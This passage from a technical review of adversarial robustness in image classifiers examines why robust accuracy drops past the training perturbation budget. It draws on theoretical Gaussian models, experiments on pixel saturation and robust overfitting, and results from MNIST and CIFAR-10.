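CIFAR-10 therefore contains useful features that a small perturbation can reverse. These features may not be the only reason for small margins. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit any useful feature. Their own experiments only sort features into robust and non-robust, without measuring how large a perturbation it takes to reverse each one.

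### One strong feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed artificial data with one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the label y with probability p, for example 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

A classifier that averages the weak features is more than 99 percent accurate if η is at least 3/√d. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, which leaves this classifier with less than 1 percent accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) at this budget. If p = 0.95, a classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy has at most 19 percent robust accuracy.

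Adversarial training resolves the conflict by discarding the weak features. The resulting classifier is right with probability p at every test budget below 1, because the attacker cannot change the sign of the strong feature at those budgets. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, a training budget of 0.08 is enough to produce this classifier. Its accuracy drops from 95 percent to zero at a test budget of 1, more than twelve times the training budget (own calculation). Discarding reversible features can therefore produce a vertical drop far from the training budget.

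Tsipras and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to features that correlate weakly with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to features below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated features also produced a robust classifier. Adding weaker features raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness.

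### Two normally distributed classes

If all the features are normally distributed, the whole robustness curve has a formula. Suppose two classes are equally common and, within each class, the features are independent and feature i has mean yμᵢ and standard deviation σ. The strength of feature i is μᵢ, which we assume is positive.

For a linear classifier that predicts the sign of w·x, the worst ℓ∞ attack with test budget ε′ again lowers y(w·x) by ε′‖w‖₁. Since y(w·x) has mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂,

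robust accuracy at ε′ = Φ( (w·μ − ε′‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The best weights for training budget ε make this fraction as large as possible at ε′ = ε. With a positive weight, feature i adds wᵢ(μᵢ − ε) to the numerator. A feature with strength below ε would therefore lower the numerator, and its best weight is zero. For the other features, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the best weights are proportional to μᵢ − ε. Together,

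wᵢ ∝ sᵢ = max(μᵢ − ε, 0)

Apart from the scaling, sᵢ is Ilyas and colleagues' measure of how useful a feature remains under attack. Features that an attacker can reverse get no weight, and those that barely survive get little.

Adversarial training minimizes a loss such as the logistic loss rather than the number of errors. With unlimited data it still finds the same weights, up to a common factor, because for any fixed ‖w‖₂ the loss falls as w·μ − ε‖w‖₁ rises (own calculation). *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) identifies broad settings in which convex losses have the same optimum as the robust error. It also derives the weights above as the best linear solution for ℓ∞ attacks. The operation that produces these weights is called soft-thresholding.

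A nonlinear classifier can't do better than the linear classifier with weights s at the training budget, as Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. Suppose the attacker moves every feature towards the other class by ε, or by μᵢ if that is smaller. The two attacked classes are then normal distributions with means s and −s. No classifier can tell these apart with accuracy above Φ(‖s‖₂/σ), and the linear classifier achieves that accuracy against every allowed attack.

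*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) restates the theorem in a simpler form that covers correlated features and many norms. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) extends the ℓ∞ solution to classes of unequal size, which changes the classifier's constant term but not its weights. For a single feature, *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) shows that once ε reaches half the distance between the class means, no rule does better than always giving the same answer.

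Weak features matter because an ℓ∞ attacker can change all of them at once. Dan and colleagues compare two datasets with d features each, noise of 1 and an attack budget of 6/√d. In the first, every feature has strength 6/√d. In the second, a single feature has strength 6 and the rest are useless. Without an attack, the two are equally easy to classify. Under attack, no classifier can exceed 50 percent accuracy on the first dataset, but the best classifier for the second is almost never wrong if d is large.

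With ℓ2 attacks, the training budget does not change the best linear classifier, just as for separable data. Its weights are proportional to μ, and its robust accuracy is Φ((‖μ‖₂ − ε′)/σ) at any useful training budget (own calculation). The ℓ2 networks that Ding and colleagues trained on MNIST come fairly close to this, since their median margins grew far more slowly than their training budgets.

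Adding a third class can make the best classifier change abruptly as ε grows. Dobriban and colleagues analysed ℓ2 attacks on three normally distributed classes arranged along a line. Among classifiers that divide the line into intervals, the best one either gives the middle class an interval wider than 2ε or never predicts it. A small increase in ε can therefore remove the middle class from the predictions.

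### The position and width of the drop

Putting the weights s into the accuracy formula shows that robust accuracy falls to 50 percent at

ε′ = ε + Σsᵢ² / Σsᵢ

This is the average strength of the surviving features, weighted by s. The drop therefore comes just past the training budget only if features with strengths just above ε have most of the weight.

The drop gets steeper as more features share the weight. Ignoring that misclassified inputs have a margin of zero, the ℓ∞ margins have a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁. For k equally weighted features this is σ/√k, so 100 features give σ/10 and 10,000 give σ/100 (own calculation). The spread shrinks through the same averaging as in Schmidt and colleagues' model of binary pixels.

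One example has 1,000 weak features of strength 0.1, 20 strong features of strength 0.5, and noise of σ = 1. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for three training budgets (own calculation).

| Test budget ε′ | Standard training | Trained at 0.05 | Trained at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| 0.1 | 84.9 | 92.0 | 96.3 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 18.4 | 91.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 81.4 |
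| 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Test budget with 50% accuracy | 0.136 | 0.161 | 0.500 |
| Standard deviation of margins | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.224 |

After ordinary training, the weak features carry 100 of the 110 units of weight, so the classifier fails at perturbations just above 0.1. Training at 0.05 reduces their share but keeps them all, and the point where accuracy drops moves only slightly. Training at 0.1 removes them, so the classifier depends on 20 strong features and its accuracy declines slowly, reaching 50 percent only at five times the training budget.

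Any training budget from 0.1 up to just below 0.5 gives the 20 strong features equal weight, and so produces the same classifier and the same robustness curve. Within this range, the drop in robust accuracy doesn't move with the training budget, because there are no features of intermediate strength for training to remove.

When features differ in strength, accuracy can drop sharply just past the training budget. Suppose there are 10,000 features of strength 0.12 and 100,000 of strength 0.03. With standard training, the classifier's accuracy falls to 50 percent at a perturbation size of 0.056. Training at 0.1 leaves only the stronger group, and accuracy falls from 97.7 percent at 0.10 to 2.3 percent at 0.14 (own calculation). But the drop stays centered at 0.12 for every training budget between 0.03 and 0.12, so again it lies above the training budget without moving with it.

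### What it takes for the drop to follow the budget

For the drop to move with the training budget, features must exist at every strength. Suppose the number of features stronger than t is proportional to e^(−t/τ). At any training budget ε, the surviving features are stronger than ε by τ on average, and accuracy falls to 50 percent at ε + 2τ. With τ = 0.03, the midpoint of the drop is always 0.06 past the training budget, and each increase of 0.1 in the budget removes 96 percent of the surviving features (own calculation).

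That loss of features is unavoidable in this model whatever the mix of strengths. Let D be the distance from the training budget to the 50 percent point, and let z = ‖s‖₂/σ, so that accuracy at the training budget is Φ(z). Raising ε slightly lowers every surviving sᵢ by the same amount, which gives

dz/dε = −z / D

The closer the drop lies behind the training budget, the faster accuracy at the training budget must decline as that budget grows.

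The MNIST networks that Ding and colleagues trained at 0.2 and 0.3 don't show this decline. Both have about 92 percent robust accuracy at their own training budgets, and D is less than 0.1 for each. If D stays below 0.1 for all training budgets between 0.2 and 0.3, z must shrink by a factor of at least 2.7, which would lower accuracy at the training budget from 92 percent to 70 percent or less (own calculation).

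Part of this mismatch could come from treating the margins as normally distributed. If nearly all the failures at 0.2 were unusual digits, z could be as high as 4 for the other images, and accuracy on those would fall only to 93 percent. A more basic difference is that the model's features are fixed, and training can only choose their weights. An MNIST network can build a new thresholding filter from the same pixels for each training budget, so a larger budget doesn't necessarily leave it with fewer useful features.

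The model therefore explains why removing weak features moves the drop to larger budgets, and why many features of similar strength make the drop steep. But a fixed set of features does not easily explain why the drop on MNIST stays so close to the training budget, whether that budget is 0.2 or 0.3, with no loss of accuracy before it.

### Training on a limited number of examples

The formulas so far assume the trainer knows the exact strength of each feature. With limited data, random variation makes some features look stronger than they are, so those just below the cut-off may keep some weight. Dan and colleagues study a classifier that estimates the class means from n training examples and puts these estimates into the formula for the best weights. They prove that its robust error exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to d/n.

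A small excess error at the training budget does not rule out a large change past it. The next table shows the results of their method for the example with 1,000 weak and 20 strong features, with a training budget of 0.1 and assuming the noise level is known (own calculation).

| Training examples | Accuracy at 0.1 | At 0.2 | At 0.3 | Budget with 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 96.3% | 91.0% | 81.4% | 0.50 |
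| 10,000 | 96.2% | 86.6% | 67.2% | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 95.2% | 72.3% | 31.6% | 0.26 |

Training on 1,000 examples instead of unlimited data lowers the classifier's accuracy by only one point at the training budget of 0.1, but by 50 points at a test budget of 0.3. This happens because a feature of strength 0.1 with weight wᵢ adds wᵢ(0.1 − ε′) to the numerator of the accuracy formula, where ε′ is the test budget. At ε′ = 0.1 this term is zero for any weight, so leftover weights on weak features barely lower accuracy. At larger test budgets, each of the roughly 500 leftover weights lowers it.

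The example favours this effect because all the weak features sit exactly at the cut-off. If their strengths were 0.05 and there were 10,000 examples, almost none of them would keep any weight. Still, the calculation offers one reason why robust accuracy could drop close to the training budget even if not all the strong features lie there, because removing borderline features completely barely lowers the training loss.

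In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) found that the effect of more training data also depends on ε. They used a simpler training loss, −y(w·x), and limited the size of each weight. If ε is at least as large as every feature's strength, then beyond some sample size, more training data raises the average loss on unperturbed inputs. In a small sample, some features look stronger than ε, so the classifier keeps them, and a larger sample corrects this mistake. If ε is well below every strength, more data always lowers the loss. For budgets just below the strengths, the loss can fall, rise and then fall again as the sample grows.

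These calculations use simplified training methods. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, calculated the accuracy of linear classifiers that minimize an ordinary adversarial loss, such as the logistic loss, on a finite training set. They let the numbers of examples n and features d grow together at a fixed ratio n/d.

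They found a critical value of n/d that depends on the class means, the noise, the norm and ε. Below it, some linear classifier almost certainly fits all the perturbed training data. The training budget then has no effect on clean accuracy with ℓ2 attacks, in line with the maximum-margin theorems for separable data, but it still has an effect with ℓ∞ attacks. In their simulations with ℓ∞ attacks, robust accuracy first fell as the budget grew, then rose, and then fell again or stayed level. The turning points depended on n/d, so two training sets with the same feature strengths but different sizes can respond differently to the same training budget.

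### Feature strengths in real images

Newer theory drops the assumption of normal distributions but doesn't supply the missing strengths. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, consider two classes with a much wider range of distributions and ℓ2 attacks of size r. They show that the difference between a classifier's robust error and the lowest possible error without an attack is at most the sum of two quantities, and at least half that sum. The first is the classifier's excess error without an attack, and the second is the probability that an input lies close enough to the decision boundary for an attack of size r to change the prediction.

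A robustness curve measures the probability that an input lies near the boundary, apart from inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues calculate how small this probability can be in the worst case, given how smoothly the class probabilities vary. They don't estimate it for any image dataset, and their rates describe the best achievable error at a given r, not the effect of testing a classifier at a larger budget than it was trained for.

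*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from real data. They repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues on five datasets of small medical images, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. They also trained networks with TRADES at the same budget, so that they would rely mainly on robust features. The table gives clean accuracy averaged over the classes, for the datasets whose figures appear in the paper's text.

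| Dataset | All features | Mainly robust features | Non-robust features only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue samples) | 88.55% | 76.08% | 59.24% | 11% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | 82.90% | 72.60% | – | – |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | – | – | 81.62% | 50% |

On all five datasets, the networks trained only on non-robust features did much better than chance on normal test images. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, both these networks and the ordinary ones had close to zero accuracy, while the adversarially trained networks had accuracies between 57 and 74 percent.

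All five datasets therefore have some useful features that an attacker can reverse within 4/255 and others that they cannot. The results don't show how far past 4/255 the surviving features last, because Mouton and colleagues used a single budget for both training and testing. Features that fail at 5/255 and features that last until 30/255 would look the same in this experiment.

Which features survive also depends on what a network manages to learn. Bhagoji and colleagues calculated a lower bound on the robust error for pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, based on pairs of images that an attacker can make identical. They found that the best robust networks of 2019 made more errors than the bound requires, and that the gap grew with the budget, especially on CIFAR-10. The bound may be too optimistic, since it covers only the images in the sample. Even so, the networks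 failed at budgets where overlap between those images did not force them to, so their robustness curves do not directly measure the feature strengths in the data.

Researchers could measure the features' strengths by repeating the relabelling experiment at several budgets and recording how much accuracy the non-robust features alone provide at each. Steady growth in accuracy would suggest that the strengths vary widely, while a jump over a narrow range of budgets would suggest that many features have similar strengths. The 2019 and 2026 experiments sorted features at one budget at a time, so neither can distinguish these cases.

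## Why the curve slopes on natural images

A CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 loses 39 points of accuracy as the test budget rises from zero to 8/255, whereas an MNIST network trained at 0.3 loses only 7 points as the budget rises from zero to 0.3. Photographs differ from handwritten digits in their pixel values, in how many examples a network needs for its robustness to generalize to new images, and perhaps in how many of them are ambiguous. Any of these differences could make accuracy fall gradually instead of sharply.

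### Greyer digits and starker photographs

Even a perfect classifier can have a steep or a gentle robustness curve, depending on how the classes are arranged in pixel space. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) compares two artificial problems in which d pixels take random values between 0 and 1. In the first, the class depends on whether the first pixel is above 0.5. The margin is that pixel's distance from 0.5, so robust accuracy falls linearly, as 1 − 2ε. In the second, the class depends on whether the sum of all the pixels is above d/2. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every pixel at once, so robust accuracy is at most 1/(4dε²). Clean accuracy is 100 percent in both problems, but with 3,072 values per image, as in CIFAR-10, and ε = 8/255, robust accuracy is 94 percent in the first and at most 8 percent in the second (own calculation).

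To test whether pixel values matter for real images, Ding, Lui and colleagues made MNIST more like CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10 more like MNIST. They smoothed each digit by averaging over small squares of pixels and then keeping, at each pixel, the larger of the averaged and the original value. This surrounds the strokes with grey. They saturated the photographs by pushing every colour value x away from mid-grey:

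x′ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image stays the same, and as p grows, every value approaches 0 or 1. People can still recognise the objects at high saturation. New networks were trained for each version and tested on images altered in the same way. The training and test budgets were 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the last column is the difference between the previous two (own calculation).

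| Images | Clean, standard training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust, adversarial training | Points lost within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 0.8 |
| MNIST, original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 | 4.1 |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5×5 pixels | 99.0 | 98.7 | 89.6 | 9.1 |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8×8 pixels | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 | 14.8 |
| CIFAR-10, original (p = 2) | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 | 42.2 |
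| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 93.3 | 80.4 | 78.1 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, every value 0 or 1 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 0.3 |

Saturation at p = 8 removes nearly all of the slope inside the training budget, yet a standard network classifies the saturated photographs almost as accurately as the originals. Smoothing MNIST digits makes the curve steeper within the budget, but even with heavy smoothing, accuracy falls far less over that range than it does on the original photographs.

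These robust accuracies come from PGD with 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, so they are probably somewhat too high. A separate check on MNIST doesn't rely on attacks and instead uses a training method that yields provable guarantees, at budgets rising to 0.3. The provable robust error was 3.00 percent on rounded digits and 37.70 percent on the originals.

Clothing shows the same contrast as digits. On Fashion-MNIST, an adversarially trained network had 81.2 percent clean accuracy and 65.3 percent robust accuracy. When Ding, Lui and colleagues replaced each picture with a black-and-white drawing of its edges, clean accuracy was 87.2 percent and robust accuracy was 86.6 percent. Even changing the brightness of CIFAR-10 photographs altered robust accuracy after retraining, but hardly affected the accuracy of standard networks.

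Saturation probably helps because it makes thresholds useful. At p = 8, even the pixel values closest to mid-grey end up about 32/255 away from it, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can't push any value across the middle (own calculation). The clean accuracies also fit this explanation. From p = 4 upwards, adversarially trained networks score about 80 percent, as a standard network does on photographs with only the values 0 and 1. They seem to use little more than which side of mid-grey each value is on, although Ding, Lui and colleagues didn't inspect the networks' filters.

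The researchers did test two other explanations. First, an attacker has less room to change pixels near 0 or 1, because pixel values can't go outside that range. But when the researchers let the attacks go outside it, robust accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points on the CIFAR-10 versions and 2 points on rounded MNIST. Second, saturation moves the classes further apart. To separate this effect from that of the pixel distribution, they reduced the contrast of the original and rounded digits until the average ℓ2 distance between classes matched that of the 5×5 smoothed digits. Robust accuracy was still 94.9 percent on the original digits and 98.5 percent on the rounded ones, compared with 89.6 percent on the smoothed ones.

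These experiments tested each network at only one non-zero budget, so they don't provide a robustness curve. The curve for saturated photographs must become steeper somewhere. At p = 16 it falls by 0.06 points per 1/255 up to the training budget, but an attacker who can change every value by 0.5 can turn any photograph grey and reduce accuracy to about 10 percent. Between 8/255 and that point, the curve must fall about nine times as fast on average (own calculation). The steep part could begin just past 8/255, as on MNIST, or much later if the networks' thresholds are near mid-grey.

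### Robustness that doesn't carry over to new images

A network might be robust up to the training budget on nearly all its training images but fall short by varying amounts on new ones. The robustness curve would then stay flat up to the budget for training images and slope for test images. Ding, Lui and colleagues recorded accuracy on training and test images for CIFAR-10 networks of three widths, set by a factor that multiplies the number of channels in the layers.

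| Width factor | Training images, clean | Training images, 8/255 | Test images, clean | Test images, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56.1 | 32.4 | 57.1 | 35.0 |
| 1 | 81.4 | 50.4 | 78.4 | 45.5 |
| 4 | 99.7 | 90.3 | 85.4 | 43.2 |

The widest network fits this account well, losing 9 points within the budget on training images and 42 on test images (own calculation). The narrower networks don't fit it at all. They lose 24 and 31 points even on training images, presumably because they are too small to fit so many perturbed photographs, and about as much on test images.

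Other wide networks show the same gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained a 40-layer network that had a robust accuracy at about 8/255 of 93.5 percent on training images and 43.5 percent on test images. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) reported a gap of about 50 points. But on MNIST with a budget of 0.1, Yang and colleagues found a gap of less than 3 points.

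For the widest network, saturation raises robust accuracy mainly by narrowing the gap between training and test images. At p = 8, robust accuracy rises from 90.3 to 99.8 percent on training images and from 43.2 to 78.1 percent on test images. Pixel values and generalisation are therefore not independent explanations.

A theoretical model by Schmidt and colleagues shows how the perturbation budget and the amount of training data needed could be linked. The model has two normally distributed classes with d features, and the noise is low enough that one training example gives 99 percent clean accuracy. Learning to resist ℓ∞ attacks of size ε takes a number of examples roughly proportional to ε²√d. With substantially fewer, no learning method can do better than guessing on average against these attacks. Doubling the budget therefore requires about four times as many examples, so a training set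 that is large enough for a small budget can be too small for a larger one. If the features are binary, however, a classifier that rounds its input needs only one example to resist the attacks.

Real networks also generalise less well at larger budgets. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that, in experiments with an 18-layer residual network, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images grew as the training budget rose from 0 to 8/255. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of ensuring robustness over a larger region around each image.

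### Robust overfitting

The gap grows when training goes on too long. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, even as the loss on perturbed training images keeps falling, a pattern they called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 56.8 percent at its peak to 48.6 percent at the end of training. On ImageNet at 4/255, it fell from 37.3 to 14.5 percent. The decline also occurred with ℓ2 attacks and with TRADES.

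Stopping training at the peak was the most effective simple remedy. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights and several ways of altering the training images, but none of these did better when training ran to the end. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline more gradual but didn't prevent it.

Overconfidence may be one cause. Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, compared a CIFAR-10 network at its peak with the same network at the end of training. By the end, it correctly classified nearly all attacked training images. They argue that the attacks used in training had become too easy to prepare the network for attacks on new images. This fits the way cross-entropy gradients shrink as a network becomes more confident in the correct class.

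But robust overfitting does not explain the slope itself. The CIFAR-10 curves in the MMA training paper slope even though Ding, Sharma and colleagues selected each network by its validation margins, a form of early stopping. Zhang, Backes and Zhang found a much smaller difference between training and test images at the peak than at the end of training. So an early-stopped network probably leaves many of its training images vulnerable within the budget too.

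The accuracy that remains well past the training budget is another problem for the idea of a blurred cliff, because poor generalisation can explain accuracy lost before the budget but not this. In the MMA paper's network trained at 8/255, 12 percent of test images still withstand attacks of 16/255. Hardly any would if margins on training images clustered just past 8/255 and margins on new images only fell short of them. Either margins on training images also spread well past the budget, or margins on new images can be larger as well as smaller than those on training images.

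A robustness curve for the training images would settle much of this. For a wide network trained to the end, the evidence above includes only clean accuracy and accuracy at 8/255. The two are nearly equal, but they don't show whether accuracy drops sharply past the budget.

Narrowing the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images also doesn't necessarily make a model much more robust on new images. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which disables random units during training, to adversarial training on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The gap shrank from 25.7 to 6.5 points. Robust accuracy on test images rose only from 54.2 to 57.9 percent, while on training images it fell from 79.9 to 64.4 percent (own calculation). The fall on training images accounts for four fifths of the reduction in the gap.

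### Distances between classes

Some photographs may be so similar to those of another class that no training could give them a large margin. Yang and colleagues looked for such cases by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distance found for any test image. It also gives half that distance (own calculation), which is the budget at which an attacker can make the two images identical by perturbing both.

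| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance | Half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 | 0.406 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 | 0.110 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.110 | 0.055 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 | 0.112 |

On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between images with different labels is 28/255, three and a half times the usual budget. Near-duplicates with different labels therefore can't explain why accuracy falls before 8/255. Yang and colleagues did find a few such near-duplicates in the training sets of SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. One SVHN picture appeared once labeled as a 1 and once as a 5.

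Yang and colleagues used distances like these to prove that a robust classifier exists. Suppose that any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that a classifier assigns each input to the class containing the nearest possible image. A perturbation smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly and has 100 percent robust accuracy at every budget below r.

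This classifier has to know every image that could belong to each class. A real one has only the training images, and a new image is never at distance 0 from them. Suppose a classifier copies the label of the nearest training image. If a new image is at distance a from the nearest training image of another class and at distance b from the nearest of its own, its margin is guaranteed to be only

d ≥ (a − b) / 2

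With a = 0.22 and b = 0.20, the guaranteed margin is only 0.01, or about 2.5/255, even though the other class is 56/255 away (own calculation). If b is larger than a, the classifier is wrong even without an attack. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls this misalignment and notes that it can occur even when the classes are far apart. Large distances between classes therefore show that a robust classifier exists, but they don't show that it can be learned from 50,000 training images.

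To check that an ordinary network could represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues trained one with access to the CIFAR-10 test images. It reached 100 percent clean accuracy and 99.99 percent robust accuracy on them at about 8/255. So neither the pixel values of those images nor the network's design forces the curve to slope before the budget. We can infer little about ambiguity from this result, however, because a network can memorise a label that it could never have worked out from the picture.

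Pixel distance is also a crude measure of ambiguity. A photograph of a cat that looks like a dog may be far from every photograph of a dog simply because the backgrounds differ. Ding, Lui and colleagues avoided ℓ∞ distances between images for a related reason: the ℓ∞ distance depends only on the pixel that differs most, so it is close to 1 for most pairs and hardly distinguishes them.

The saturated photographs are a better test because they show the same cats and dogs. At p = 16, the network misclassifies 20 percent of them without an attack, but attacks at 8/255 change its prediction on only 1.6 percent. Difficulty alone doesn't produce a slope here, because the network misclassifies most hard images outright, with a margin of zero, instead of classifying them correctly with small margins.

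Difficulty could still matter more in the original photographs, where the evidence for the right class is often faint. Saturation at p = 8 turns pixel values of 0.45 and 0.55 into 0.22 and 0.78, increasing the difference between them from 0.10 to 0.56 (own calculation). An attack of 8/255 could erase much of the original difference but little of the saturated one. If photographs vary in how much of their evidence is this faint, their margins will vary too. Training margins stay near zero for some images and grow for others, which is consistent with this explanation, but a network that is too small could also produce this pattern.

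### Larger networks and more data

If pixel values alone determined the margins, neither a larger network nor more photographs would change the slope. If the cause is poor generalisation, more data should raise robust accuracy on test images towards its level on training images, leaving more accuracy to lose past the budget. A larger network trained on the same data might only widen the gap between training and test robust accuracy. If many photographs are ambiguous however the network is trained, robust accuracy should stop improving well below clean accuracy.

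When the network's width factor increases from 1 to 4, robust accuracy rises by 40 points on training images but falls by 2 on test images. Those networks trained for a fixed number of steps, so robust overfitting may have lowered the wider one's test accuracy. When Rice and colleagues compared networks at their peak robust accuracy during training, accuracy on test images kept improving with width.

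More training data helps more clearly. Ding, Lui and colleagues trained on subsets of different sizes and found that robust accuracy levelled off at about 27,000 training images on the MNIST versions but was still rising with the full training set on the CIFAR-10 versions. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 photographs labelled by a standard network, and peak robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 53.3 to 59.8 percent. By 2024, according to Hagai and Weiss, networks trained with additional data had passed 70 percent. These gains are evidence against the idea that pixel values set a fixed limit on robust accuracy, and no ceiling caused by ambiguous images has appeared so far.

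*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) describes theoretical cases in which a robust model's test loss rises with the size of the training set, at least for a while. The CIFAR-10 results so far don't look like that.

The extra data could have raised the whole curve, so higher robust accuracy at 8/255 does not by itself mean a sharper bend there. Rice and colleagues tested their ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks only at 8/255. The TRADES network and the network of Xu and colleagues give a hint of a sharper bend, because they lose accuracy slightly faster just past 8/255 than just before it, unlike the plain network in the MMA paper. This would be expected if better generalisation sharpened the bend, but the networks also differ in training method and size.

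## Training methods that move or flatten the drop

On CIFAR-10, training on larger perturbations helps only a little, although it should move the collapse in robust accuracy if the collapse happens because the network never trained on perturbations past its budget. Ding and colleagues found that doubling the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised robust accuracy at 16/255 from 12.33 to 22.73 percent, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.14 to 68.86 percent. The two networks have almost the same robust accuracy at 8/255. Increasing the training budget to 20/255 raises robust accuracy at 16/255 by less than two further points and lowers clean accuracy by almost eight more.

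The area under a robustness curve is the average margin, which measures overall robustness. For training budgets of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20/255, the average margins are about 6.5, 8.1, 8.7, 8.8 and 8.6, in units of 1/255, using the area up to a test budget of 32/255 (own calculation). Raising the training budget past 12/255 hardly changes the average, because larger margins on some images are offset by an increase in the number of images with no margin.

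### Why large fixed budgets fail

Training at a fixed budget of 24/255, 28/255 or 32/255 leaves the network at chance. A network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 on every image (own calculation), and no attack can raise it because the output doesn't depend on the image. Training escapes this solution only if it finds weights with a lower worst-case loss. That is hard at the start, when margins are close to zero and nearly every attack of size 24/255 succeeds.

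Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, showed how a large budget destabilises logistic regression. Let d(x) be the distance of an image from the boundary, with a positive sign on the side labelled +1 and a negative sign on the other. Under the worst ℓ2 perturbation, the training loss is

L = E[ log(1 + exp(−‖w‖₂ · (y·d(x) − ε))) ]

Adversarial training therefore subtracts ε from every image's distance to the boundary. If the distance is smaller than ε, the result is negative, and shrinking ‖w‖₂ lowers that image's loss. When this is true of most images, training can lower the overall loss by shrinking the weights, without finding a better boundary.

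Galloway and colleagues concluded that adversarial training is inherently limited to small perturbations. They recommended at least reducing ε during training, as people do with the learning rate, and ideally giving each image its own ε.

### Growing the budget during training

Ding and colleagues instead followed their Theorem 3.1 and grew ε from zero over the first 50 epochs, then held it at its final value. By the time ε is large, the network can already classify many images correctly under perturbations that would have fooled it before training.

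Besides fixing the failed CIFAR-10 run at 24/255, this schedule worked at 28/255 and 32/255, but the resulting networks are not very accurate. The network whose training budget grew to 32/255 has the flattest curve of all, losing only 6 points between test budgets of 4/255 and 16/255 (own calculation), but a curve can be flat simply because there is little accuracy to lose. This network's clean accuracy is only 38.80 percent, and the network trained with a fixed budget of 8/255 is more accurate at every test budget up to 12/255.

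On MNIST, increasing the training perturbation budget barely reduces accuracy. The table shows robust accuracy in percent under Ding and colleagues' combined white-box and transfer attacks, and includes two training methods discussed below.

| Training (ℓ∞) | ε = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.3 | 98.96 | 97.90 | 96.00 | 91.76 | 0.22 |
| Grown to 0.3 | 99.10 | 97.97 | 95.66 | 90.09 | 0.00 |
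| Fixed at 0.4 | 96.64 | 94.69 | 91.57 | 86.49 | 77.47 |
| Grown to 0.4 | 98.98 | 98.12 | 96.29 | 93.01 | 78.96 |
| Grown to 0.45 | 98.89 | 97.91 | 96.34 | 93.29 | 87.28 |
| MMA, limit 0.45 | 98.95 | 97.87 | 96.01 | 92.59 | 85.24 |
| TRADES at 0.3 | 99.47 | 98.81 | 97.27 | 94.11 | 0.05 |

Gradually increasing the perturbation budget during training doesn't remove the drop, but changing the final budget moves it. When the budget grows to 0.3, the network's robust accuracy falls from 90% to zero between perturbation sizes of 0.3 and 0.4, just as it does with a fixed budget.

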